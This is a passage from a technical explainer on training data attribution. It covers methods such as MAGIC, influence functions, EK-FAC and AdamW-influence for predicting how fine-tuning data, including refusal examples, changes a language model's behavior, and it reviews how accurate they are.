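An exact gradient isn't always useful. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training setups often gave infinite or unhelpful gradients, because tiny changes in the data changed the outcome erratically. For an image classifier, they fixed much of this by, for example, widening the network and making its final outputs smaller, which lowered accuracy slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom report that a few hundred steps of earlier training are enough to make the rest of a run well behaved. Fine-tuning has an advantage because it starts from a model that has already had far more training than that.

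Very long runs also cause numerical trouble. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the carried gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. This compounds to a factor of only about 1.6 over 100 steps but more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and the largest number in single precision is about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient's size as it was carried back made all the scores finite, but they predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance.

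### How well the predictions match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used REPLAY to predict what happens to a model's loss on particular test examples when part of the training data is missing. They tested the method, also called MAGIC, in three settings:

- an image classifier, ResNet-9, trained from scratch on the CIFAR-10 dataset
- GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text
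- Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on three instruction datasets and tested on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. This run trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA.

They measured fidelity with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a common metric. A researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, such as 1% of the total, and for each subset retrains the model without it and measures φ. The predicted change is minus the sum of the removed examples' contributions. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured values across the subsets, usually averaged over many test examples.

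With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Two older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, scored only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than random guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also got the size of the changes nearly right, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. The older methods' predictions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

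Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own code and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates the run as a few long segments, scored 0.387, and EK-FAC scored 0.257.

The score falls as more of the training data is removed, because the linear prediction extrapolates further from the original run. How fast it falls depends on the task. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured 0.91 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages from simple stories, the score was above 0.99 in both cases.

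The tests behind these scores are easier than the developer's problem in two ways. The retrained models have the same starting parameters and data order as the original, so the tests measure how one particular run would have changed. Bergson, for instance, removes an example by setting its loss weight to zero, which leaves every batch otherwise intact. A developer who deletes the example from the file and reshuffles the data gets a different run. The tests also remove random subsets, while a developer would remove the examples with the worst scores, whose combined effect is much larger.

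Quirke and colleagues used LoRA again to fine-tune a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on 130 million tokens, mostly from texts related to hazardous knowledge. They then used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. So the high-scoring tokens did matter, but the comparison doesn't show whether the scores predicted the size of the increase.

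#### The price of each additional behavior

Each φ still needs its own backward pass, though a single φ can be an average over any number of prompts. Ilyas and Engstrom write that, in practice, a pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues looked for a way to cover many measures with less computation. Their method runs a backward pass and a forward pass for each of a few well-chosen mixtures of the measures, then estimates the individual effects from the results. With 50 backward passes for 500 test examples, the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.995 to 0.39 on the story model. With 100 passes, it was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the story model. A developer who cares about a handful of behaviors is better off running a full pass for each.

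*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a method based on forward passes. After a preparation stage, it can predict what a model would output in any given situation if any chosen part of its training data had been left out, and the developer doesn't have to list the behaviors beforehand. For a prediction error of ε, the preparation takes about 1/ε² times as much compute as ordinary training, apart from logarithmic factors, and requires storing about 1/ε² models, so halving the error roughly quadruples both. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the stability of training, which Gunn has checked only in minimal experiments with a tiny language model.

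### Predicting a run that has not happened

REPLAY begins at the end of a run and reloads its states, but a developer who wants a forecast has not done the run yet. The calculation therefore needs a reference run that is similar enough to the planned one. There are at least three candidates.

| Reference run | Compute needed first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The planned run with the new examples at zero weight | One full run | Describes a model that has learned nothing from the new examples |
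| An earlier run of the same pipeline | None, if the developer can reproduce it exactly | Scores of individual examples may not carry over |
| A run on a smaller model | One cheaper run | The smaller model may respond differently to the same data |

#### New examples at zero weight

Engstrom and colleagues add candidate examples to a training step but multiply each example's loss by a weight of zero, so the examples don't affect the run. They can still take the derivative with respect to each of these weights, which estimates the effect of adding a little of that example.

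They used this to choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B from a pool of about 270,000 examples. On BBH, a reasoning benchmark, the model scored 36.7% with the chosen data and 35.2% with either all the data or data chosen by LESS. On MMLU, the scores were 42.5%, 41.2% and 41.8%, in the same order. The procedure repeatedly changed part of the selection, using only the sign of each derivative, and retrained the model. The gains suggest that the signs were often right but are little evidence that the sizes were accurate.

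The predicted contributions are likely to be the wrong size for a large set of similar examples. In the one-parameter model, a reference run with both examples at zero weight leaves θ at 0. Each example's predicted contribution is then 2, for a total of 4, but the true total is 3. The contributions from the run that used both examples add up to 2. Averaging the two totals gives the correct answer, as Langland and Baker's average of two slopes did for weather forecasts, but it requires a run that includes the new examples.

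The thousand refusals in the developer's plan would probably behave the same way. In a reference run without them, the model rarely refuses, so each refusal has a large residual and seems to have a large effect. In the real run, the model may learn most of the behavior from the first few hundred refusals, so the rest would add little.

#### An earlier run of the same pipeline

A company that fine-tunes models regularly could compute scores on its last run and apply them to the next. Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest this works for kinds of data but not for individual examples.

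They scored blocks of 512 tokens over short stretches of training. On the larger model, with 152 million parameters, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four stretches of 100 steps. They then ranked the same blocks in runs of the smaller model that differed only in batch size, optimizer or a numerical setting, and the correlations between rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. A run with large batches and a run with a different optimizer each had an LDS of at least 0.84 on its own retraining tests, yet their rankings correlated at 0.012. Correlations were about as low when the random seed changed.

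Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging over seeds turns predictions for single runs into a prediction of average behavior. If the scores from two runs correlate at 0.05, a developer would have to average about 19 runs to get a result that correlates at 0.5 with the average of another 19.

Patterns across kinds of data were more stable. The arithmetic data came in four formats, and two of them, worked examples and simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", were overrepresented among the extreme scores in run after run. On the larger model, these formats were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and about equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. The pattern therefore shows which formats the model is sensitive to, but not whether they help.

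Lee and colleagues deleted one format at a time and continued training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after deleting the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 without simple facts, and about 140 without either one of the other two formats. Ranking the four formats by how much their deletion hurt performance gave the same order as ranking them by their share of the most helpful blocks. But two rankings of only four items can easily match by chance, and the worked examples had the same layout as the test problems.

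#### A smaller model

Both the reference run and the backward pass take less compute on a smaller model. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) made small stand-ins for choosing training data by compressing the target model, then adjusting the result to keep its gradients and outputs close to the original's. For Qwen3-4B, data selected with a 1.5-billion-parameter stand-in was better than data selected with Qwen3-1.7B, a ready-made model from the same family.

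They also compressed a small network with a standard method and tracked its loss and its ranking of the training examples by estimated effect. The ranking deteriorated much faster than the loss, so a small model that performs almost as well as the large one can still be a poor guide to which examples matter. The study used scores from separate checkpoints and judged them by how well the selected data worked. It is harder to know whether errors stay small when a calculation follows a whole run, because each step multiplies in another factor from the stand-in model.

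### When a trial run is cheaper

The simplest alternative is a trial run with the new batch. Suppose a full prediction takes as much compute as three to five training runs per measure, and trial runs require one baseline run plus one run for each option.

| Question | Prediction | Trial runs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 1 batch on 1 behavior | 3–5 runs | 2 runs |
| Effect of 10 batches on 50 behaviors | 150–250 runs | 11 runs |
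| Effect of each of 1,000 examples on 2 behaviors | 6–10 runs | 1,001 runs |

Prediction uses less compute than trial runs only when there are several times as many options as behaviors. For a single batch, a trial run uses less compute and includes all the nonlinear effects.

A trial run's result is exact only for the seed it used. In Lee and colleagues' random deletions, three seeds gave 143, 146 and 155 correct answers out of 200. A five-answer difference between two batches run once each could easily be chance, so the developer needs several runs of each. To find the troublesome examples among a thousand, the developer can again combine the methods, retraining only to check the group with the worst predicted effects.

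### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far assumes that later batches stay the same when an early example changes. That assumption fails in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. It produces a set of responses, a scoring system rewards or penalizes them, and an update makes the rewarded ones more probable. The updated model then generates the next set.

Feedback of this kind can greatly enlarge an early change. Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of refusing, and the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. With a learning rate of 1, each round raises the log-odds by P(1 − P) on average, where P is the probability of refusing. A model that starts at P = 1% reaches about 2% after 50 rounds. If an early example first raises P to 2%, the model reaches about 17% in the same number of rounds, because it starts out producing twice as many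 refusals to learn from. The gap in log-odds between the two runs grows from 0.7 to about 2.3. A calculation that kept the sampled responses fixed would miss this growth.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Snapshot of Influence* that errors from ignoring this channel may compound exponentially over rounds. They also note that sampling is random and has no derivative. They therefore limit the calculation to a single round of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, during which the data doesn't change. Shu and colleagues likewise score each response for the coming update and don't follow its effect into later rounds.

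In *RL-IF*, Liu and colleagues continue through later rounds by using the same identity as the score-function estimator. In simplified notation, one update changes the shift to

Δ_new = (I − ηH)Δ + SΔ₀, with S = −η × average of ∇ℓ(x) ∇log p(x)ᵀ

Here Δ is the shift just before the update, and Δ₀ is the shift in the model that generated the round's data. ℓ(x) is the loss on sample x, and p(x) is the probability that the model produces it. The first term is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The second multiplies the estimated change in how often each sample would appear by that sample's effect on the parameters. In practice, Liu and colleagues approximate p(x) by the probability of the chosen action in its situation, which leaves out how often the situation arises.

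The second term made almost no difference in their tests. On the two robot-control tasks, leaving it out changed the LDS by no more than about 0.001. But those tests covered only two rounds, too few for much feedback to build up, and the training also penalized large changes to the model's behavior in each round. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the relative size of the sampling effect, and the bound grows with the number of rounds. They write that the effect need not be small in general.

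They also used the method, without the sampling term, to make GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, less toxic. The procedure trains for up to five rounds, scores every sample by its effect on the model at the end of those rounds, discards the most harmful samples, then goes back and repeats the rounds with the rest. On average, it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training, counting the extra computation, and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' single-round filter. The first pass through each group of rounds serves as the reference run, so the procedure can improve rounds it has already run but can't predict later ones.

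## How the method relates to training data attribution

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behavior depends on particular training examples. TracIn and MAGIC are both attribution methods. So is the influence function, the best known of them, although its formula contains no training steps:

Δφ per unit of extra weight = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of one example's loss, and H is the Hessian of the average loss over the training data, both evaluated at the trained model's parameters. Each of the N training examples has a weight of 1/N in that average, so deleting one changes φ by about ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ/N.

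The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. Extra weight on one example moves the minimum, and H⁻¹ determines how far. The minimum barely moves where the loss curves steeply, but it can move a long way where the loss is almost flat.

### From training steps to influence functions

The same formula follows from the backward pass through a training run. Suppose plain gradient descent on all the data has reached a minimum, and one example then gets a small extra weight ε. Each further step adds a shift of −ηε∇ℓ to the parameters, and each later step multiplies the existing shift by I − ηH. After K steps, the shift is

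−ηε [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹] ∇ℓ

Along a direction with curvature h, the bracket times η is the geometric series η + η(1 − ηh) + η(1 − ηh)² and so on, with K terms. If ηh is between 0 and 2, the series approaches η/(ηh) = 1/h as K grows. With the matrix H in place of h, it approaches H⁻¹, and multiplying by ∇φ gives the influence function. With K = 1, only the first term, η, remains, which gives the one-step formula.

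The influence function is therefore also an adjoint calculation. Because H is symmetric, software can compute H⁻¹∇φ once per behavior and then take its inner product with each example's gradient. MAGIC multiplies the factors from the actual training steps, while the influence function assumes that every step has the same curvature and that training continues until the effect settles.

Fine-tuning usually stops much earlier. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that cutting the series off after K steps is roughly the same as adding 1/(ηK) to every curvature. Researchers usually add such a constant, called damping, anyway, because a flat direction would otherwise give an infinite result. The table shows the size of the shift per unit of gradient and extra weight for a learning rate η of 0.1. The last column uses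 damping of 0.01, which corresponds to 1,000 steps.

| Curvature | After 1 step | After 1,000 steps | Influence function | Damped influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 63 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 95 | 1,000 | 91 |

In the steep direction, the influence function matches the result of 1,000 steps. In the flattest direction, it is ten times too large without damping, but adding damping brings it close to the result. Ignoring the flat directions would not solve the problem. When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the calculation to steep directions in two small image classifiers, it predicted the effects of retraining clearly worse.

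### Training with many possible endpoints

Neural networks have many minima, and the one a run reaches depends on its random starting point and batch order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the trained model as a random draw from all the models that training on a dataset could produce. It uses a tangent-linear calculation to follow the effect of one example's weight in the loss forward through training. Each step multiplies the effect by I − ηH for that batch and adds a new contribution if the batch contains the example.

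They prove that, under certain conditions, the result converges to the influence function plus a component along flat directions. This component depends on the history of the run, so it can't be obtained from the influence function. The loss need not be convex or have a single minimum, because the proof applies at whichever local minimum the run approaches. However, the learning rate must shrink toward zero at a suitable pace, the example's gradient must have no component along a flat direction, and training must approach the minimum quickly enough.

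For a small network trained on a dataset about concrete, the predictions from the two methods reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The flat directions hardly affected the measured output, which helps explain why influence functions can work on neural networks. However, the theorem assumes a long run of stochastic gradient descent, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning with AdamW for a few hundred steps.

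Mlodozeniec and colleagues also suggest why influence functions often do poorly when researchers test them by retraining without a single example. Deleting one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models very little, while changing the random seed can change a model a lot. A low correlation between predicted and measured effects may therefore come from noise in the retraining, even if the estimate of the average effect is good.

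### What the main methods keep and drop

*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2024) divides attribution methods into those that retrain the model on different subsets of the data, those that find examples with similar internal representations, and those that use gradients. Retraining is the most accurate but takes far too much compute for a large model. Similarity has no clear connection to how the model would change if an example were left out of training. In mid-2024, Cheng, Bae and colleagues considered influence functions the most feasible option for language models, and TracIn and unrolled differentiation impractical. MAGIC and other methods have since made unrolling possible for some fine-tuning runs.

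The gradient methods differ mainly in how much of the training run and the curvature they keep.

| Method | What it uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Inner products of gradients at several checkpoints | Curvature, and an example's effect on later steps |
| TRAK | Randomly compressed gradients, with a curvature correction | Information lost in compression, and the order of training |
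| EK-FAC | Gradients and approximate curvature at one checkpoint | Interactions between layers, and the order of training |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients, with a curvature correction | Information lost in compression, and the order of training |
| SOURCE | Average gradients and curvature for a few segments of the run | Changes within each segment |
| MAGIC | Every step of the run | Nonlinear effects of changing the data |

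EK-FAC makes the influence function practical by simplifying H. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so the curvature matrix for that layer alone would have 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC instead uses two matrices of 16.8 million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It combines them to get the main directions of curvature, then measures the size of the gradients along each direction. The result approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute for H that never has negative curvature.

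The simplification can reduce accuracy. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues started from EK-FAC and improved the result with a few hundred further steps of the series for H⁻¹. On an image classifier, with half of the training data removed at a time, the correlation with retraining was 0.6 after they averaged estimates from several trained models, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

SOURCE applies the series separately to each segment of a run. It assumes that gradients and curvature are constant within a segment, which reduces the long product of factors to a few sums like the one above. SOURCE can therefore roughly distinguish examples used early in the run from those used late.

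### Fidelity and speed in one comparison

The study that introduced the *dattri-LLM* software library compared several of these methods on three language models. It trained each model on 512 short Wikipedia passages for 16 AdamW updates, then replayed the training 50 times, leaving out one passage each time. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in loss on a new passage, averaged over 64 new passages. The times are for scoring all 64 new passages on one GPU and exclude the original training.

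| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | Too large | Too large |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | Too large | Not run |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | Not run |
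| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

The compressed versions of AdamW-influence average the results of ten random selections of gradient entries. On the two larger models, the version with 8,192 entries was the most accurate of the methods that ran, and it took less than three minutes. SOURCE did well on GPT-2, but on Qwen it took almost eight hours and had the lowest fidelity.

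The test suits methods that follow individual steps, because influence functions assume that training has settled, and 16 updates are far too few for that. Three of the library's five authors also worked on the paper that introduced AdamW-influence. The scores are not comparable with those that Quirke and colleagues measured on GPT-2, because their test removed random subsets instead of single passages. SOURCE and EK-FAC were much further behind MAGIC in that test than in this one. The ranking of methods is therefore more informative than any one score. Both studies measured losses on ordinary text, not refusals.

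### From explanation to prediction

Attribution usually concerns examples the model has already been trained on, while a developer planning a fine-tuning run wants to add new ones. To first order, adding and deleting an example have equal and opposite effects, but the two estimates err in different directions.

Linear least squares shows this exactly. Suppose adding an example closes 90% of the gap between the model's output and the example's target. After training, only a tenth of the gap remains, so an influence function computed at that point gives a tenth of the example's true effect. One computed before training on the example gives ten times the true effect. Both estimates are accurate only if the example closes very little of its gap, so they may be accurate for one refusal among a thousand similar ones but not for the thousand together.

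A score is also specific to one checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues point out that influence functions can't distinguish removing an example early in training from removing it late, and that they don't apply to training in several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. A developer can still analyze the fine-tuning stage alone, but scores from one run may be of little use for judging individual examples in another, as Lee and colleagues found with MAGIC.

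The formula also requires the finished model. Before the run, a developer could instead use the current model's gradients and curvature, with damping of 1/(ηK) for a planned run of K steps. This in effect treats the whole run as a single segment in SOURCE. It assumes the gradients stay constant, so it will tend to overstate the effect of a long run, much like a reference run with the new examples at zero weight.

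### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

A developer who finds a troublesome example can delete it, or keep the request and write a different response. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these options on four open models with one to seven billion parameters. The main behavior they studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their φ was the average log-probability of abstaining responses to 300 such questions.

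They used EK-FAC to find the training examples with the highest and lowest influence on φ. Each group made up 2.5% of the data. For each group, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, then retrained the model with the data in the same order. Deleting or doubling examples had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses as abstentions reliably increased abstention, and rewriting them as direct answers reduced it. Both effects were usually much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

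The experiment was repeated with safety refusals on OLMo2-7B. The table shows results for the examples that EK-FAC predicted would most increase refusals, and for random controls. The first two benchmarks contain harmful requests, while XSTest checks whether the model refuses safe prompts that look unsafe. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
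|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to oppose refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Random examples rewritten to oppose refusal | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Doubling the weight of these examples should have made the model safer, but both safety scores fell slightly. Rewriting them as refusals raised both scores. Choosing the right examples mattered less when the goal was to make the model less safe, at least on WildJailbreak, where rewriting random examples reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the chosen ones.

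Luo and colleagues interpret the drop on XSTest as a sign that the model refuses too many harmless requests, which would be the spillover the developer worries about. But rewriting the same examples to oppose refusal lowered the score to exactly the same value, so the score can't be measuring excessive refusal alone.

The weak results for deletion and doubling are evidence against using EK-FAC scores to forecast the effects of reweighting. They don't rule out a first-order forecast of rewriting, which subtracts the old response's contribution from the new one's. Luo and colleagues replaced the original responses with abstentions and recomputed the influence scores for abstention, using the final checkpoint of the unmodified run. The scores rose sharply, and those of the examples that had seemed to reduce abstention changed sign. This matches the direction of the effect after retraining, but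 they didn't test whether the new scores predicted its size.

### Running the calculation in reverse

Some attribution methods estimate the effects of a training step in reverse, by changing the model slightly toward a behavior and comparing each example's loss before and after. For example, to find which of a thousand planned refusal examples would make a model refuse harmless requests, a developer could briefly train a copy of the model to refuse such requests. The planned examples whose loss falls most are the most likely to cause the problem. This method doesn't need a separate gradient for each example, and it works for examples the model hasn't been trained on.

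In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari (2026) used the idea to select fine-tuning data for Llama-3-8B from a pool of 36,864 examples, given 1,024 examples of the target task. They trained a model on 4,096 random examples from the pool for four epochs. After each epoch, they trained a copy on the target examples at a tenth of the learning rate and recorded how the loss on each remaining example in the pool changed.

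They then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples, half with high scores and half chosen at random. In all five combinations of target and pool, the model had a lower test loss than one trained on random data. It also did better than LESS in four of the five. Scoring and selection took 2 hours and 3 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 5 minutes for LESS. As with LESS, selecting data successfully doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

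The forward and reversed scores agree to first order for a single small step of plain gradient descent. Over a longer run they can differ, because the factors I − ηH multiply in a different order. Jain and colleagues prove that the two scores become equal if training converges to a strict local minimum, where both match the influence function. They consider such a minimum unrealistic for fine-tuning, but prove a similar result for a linear model with more parameters than training examples.

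In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to make a generated passage more probable and another to make it less probable, then compare the two copies' losses on every training example. Training in both directions can cancel some of the error from curvature. Suppose an example's loss changes by 2s + 3s² after a step of size s. A step of 0.1 changes it by 0.23 and a step of −0.1 changes it by −0.17. Half the difference is 0.20, which is the first-order effect. The method also divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its curvature, so the score is closer to an influence function than to a plain inner product.

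In one test, Berdoz and colleagues took a small model trained on Wikipedia and gave it one more training step on the ten examples their method scored highest for a passage. The passage's probability changed by 77.7% on average, compared with 57.0% for examples chosen by BM25, a standard word-matching search, and 8.9% for TrackStar, which they ran without one of its usual corrections. Random examples changed it by 8.8%. In another test, they deleted the top examples from a set of literary texts and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the passages rose more than when they deleted the examples chosen by the other methods, but this test covered only four passages.

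Their score is the absolute change in loss, so it shows which examples affect the passage's probability but not whether they raise or lower it. A developer who wants to prevent unwanted refusals would have to keep the sign of the change.

The reversed approach has to run every candidate through the model again for each new behavior. Storing the gradients avoids this, but one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compress each gradient to a short list of signs and a few scale factors. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per example than the other compression methods did with 1,536. The developer can then score a new behavior from one new gradient of φ, as long as the model hasn't changed since the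 gradients were stored.

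## Where the linear prediction fails

Every method so far assumes that effects are proportional, so halving the weight of a set of examples should halve their effect on a behavior. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng and colleagues measured how accurate predictions based on this assumption remain over a training run.

The test repeats a finished training run with one example left out of one update. Later batches stay the same, so the example is still used if it appears again in a later epoch. An attribution method should predict the resulting change in loss on a test example.

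Predictions can be wrong for three reasons. The formula may not match the training procedure, for instance if it assumes plain gradient descent but the developer used AdamW. Even a matching formula is only a linear approximation of a nonlinear process. Finally, rounding and GPU operations can make two runs of the same program differ slightly. Deng and colleagues found this last effect relatively small, and it affects retraining too.

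### Accounting for the optimizer

Deng and colleagues developed AdamW-influence to fix the mismatch. Leaving out an example changes the gradient at one step, and the method tracks that change through the parameters and both of AdamW's moving averages to the end of the run. They compared it with SGD-influence, which does the same calculation for plain gradient descent. The table shows the rank correlations between each method's predictions and the measured effects.

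| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
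| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row, but its advantage comes from matching the optimizer. When the researchers trained the digit networks with plain gradient descent, SGD-influence did better, scoring 0.968 for the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.746 for AdamW-influence.

The Llama rows are the closest to a developer's situation, and in them the score falls from 0.665 to 0.276 as the learning rate rises. Even the highest of these rates is low. The run used 512 examples in batches of 8, or 64 updates, but the learning rate was scheduled to rise gradually over 100, so the run would have ended before reaching the stated rate. Elsewhere in the study, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on other data at 4 × 10⁻⁵, almost seven times the highest rate in the table.

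Nonlinearity causes only part of the error. For language models, AdamW-influence also keeps only a random selection of gradient entries and approximates the curvature. But it does both at every learning rate, so these shortcuts probably don't explain the fall in accuracy.

### Why the error grows with the steps remaining

At each step, the linear formula gets the effect of an earlier shift slightly wrong, by an amount that grows with the square of the shift. This error carries forward through the run, and each later step adds a new one.

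Suppose an example shifts one parameter by 0.1, and each later step reduces the shift by η times its square, with η = 0.1. The linear formula omits the squared term, so it predicts that the shift stays at 0.1. The true shift is 0.099 after one step, about 0.091 after 10 and about 0.05 after 100, so the prediction is too large by 1%, 10% and 100% respectively.

With a learning rate ten times smaller, the error would take 100 steps to reach 10%. With a shift ten times larger, such as one from a group of similar examples, the error would reach about 100% after 10 steps.

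Deng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 show the same pattern. They trained it for three epochs on 512 passages (48 updates) and, in a longer run, on 1,024 passages of the same length (96 updates). At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the score fell only from 0.810 in the shorter run to 0.785 in the longer one. At 10⁻⁴, it fell from 0.672 to 0.327.

Lowering the learning rate is only a partial solution, because the developer then needs more steps to change the model as much. Deng and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed when they varied the learning rate, so the model also changed least in the runs with the most predictable effects.

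Predictions over a few steps are much more reliable. In the digit networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of the run, even at a learning rate of 10⁻³. For single steps of DPO and PPO training, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found a squared correlation close to 1 between first-order predictions and the exact drop in loss.

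In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) measured the linear range of a language model. For each of 100 facts, they moved the parameters of one layer of Qwen3-4B a set distance in the direction that raises the logit of the correct answer. They compared the predicted and actual changes in that logit.

| Distance moved | Slope (1 = predictions have the right size) | R² |
|---|---|---|
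| 10⁻⁵ | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 10⁻² | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.21 | 0.19 |

At a distance of 10⁻², the predictions were still almost perfectly correlated with the results, but the slope had dropped to 0.89. At 10⁻¹, the predictions were nearly useless. These distances are measured in parameter space, so they can't be compared with the learning rates in Deng and colleagues' study.

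### How far ahead to look

A one-step prediction avoids most of this error, but it leaves out how later training alters the change. To look for the best compromise, Deng and colleagues used the predictions to select training data. At each step they drew 64 candidate examples, estimated how much each would lower the validation loss K steps later, and trained on the best 32.

For the fully connected digit network, the best horizon K fell as the learning rate rose, from 25 at 10⁻⁴ to 10 at 10⁻³ and 5 at 10⁻². No horizon longer than 25 was tested, so the best K at 10⁻⁴ may be higher. For Llama 3.2-1B, K was set to 2.

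They also compared this with choosing the data in advance, using scores from a complete earlier run. When they fine-tuned Llama on half of the candidates from Tulu 3, an instruction dataset, choosing during training gave a perplexity of 1.886 and choosing in advance gave 1.957. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. The shorter horizon may not be the only cause of the difference, because choosing during training also adapts the selection to the current model. But a developer who can pause a run could benefit in the same way by making a new short forecast every few steps instead of one long forecast at the start.

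### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived a proxy for the error, which a developer can compute along the original run. For each parameter, one step adds an error of roughly

η (‖s‖² / √v + (Hs)² / v)

Here s is the predicted shift in all the parameters, Hs is the change this shift causes in that parameter's gradient, and v is AdamW's average of that parameter's squared gradients. The proxy is the sum of the errors over the remaining steps.

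Across 4,992 training examples, the proxy had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the predicted parameters. A developer could use it to see which predictions to trust least, but the test covered only the two small digit networks.

In the fully connected network, almost all of the error that remained after matching the optimizer came from predicting the parameters rather than from the curvature of the output measure. This is expected, because one example in one step shifts the parameters very little. The curvature can matter much more for a large group of examples.

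### When examples overlap

To predict the effect of a group, most methods add up the effects of its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples. If uᵢ is the shift in the parameters from adding example i, the estimate for a group is

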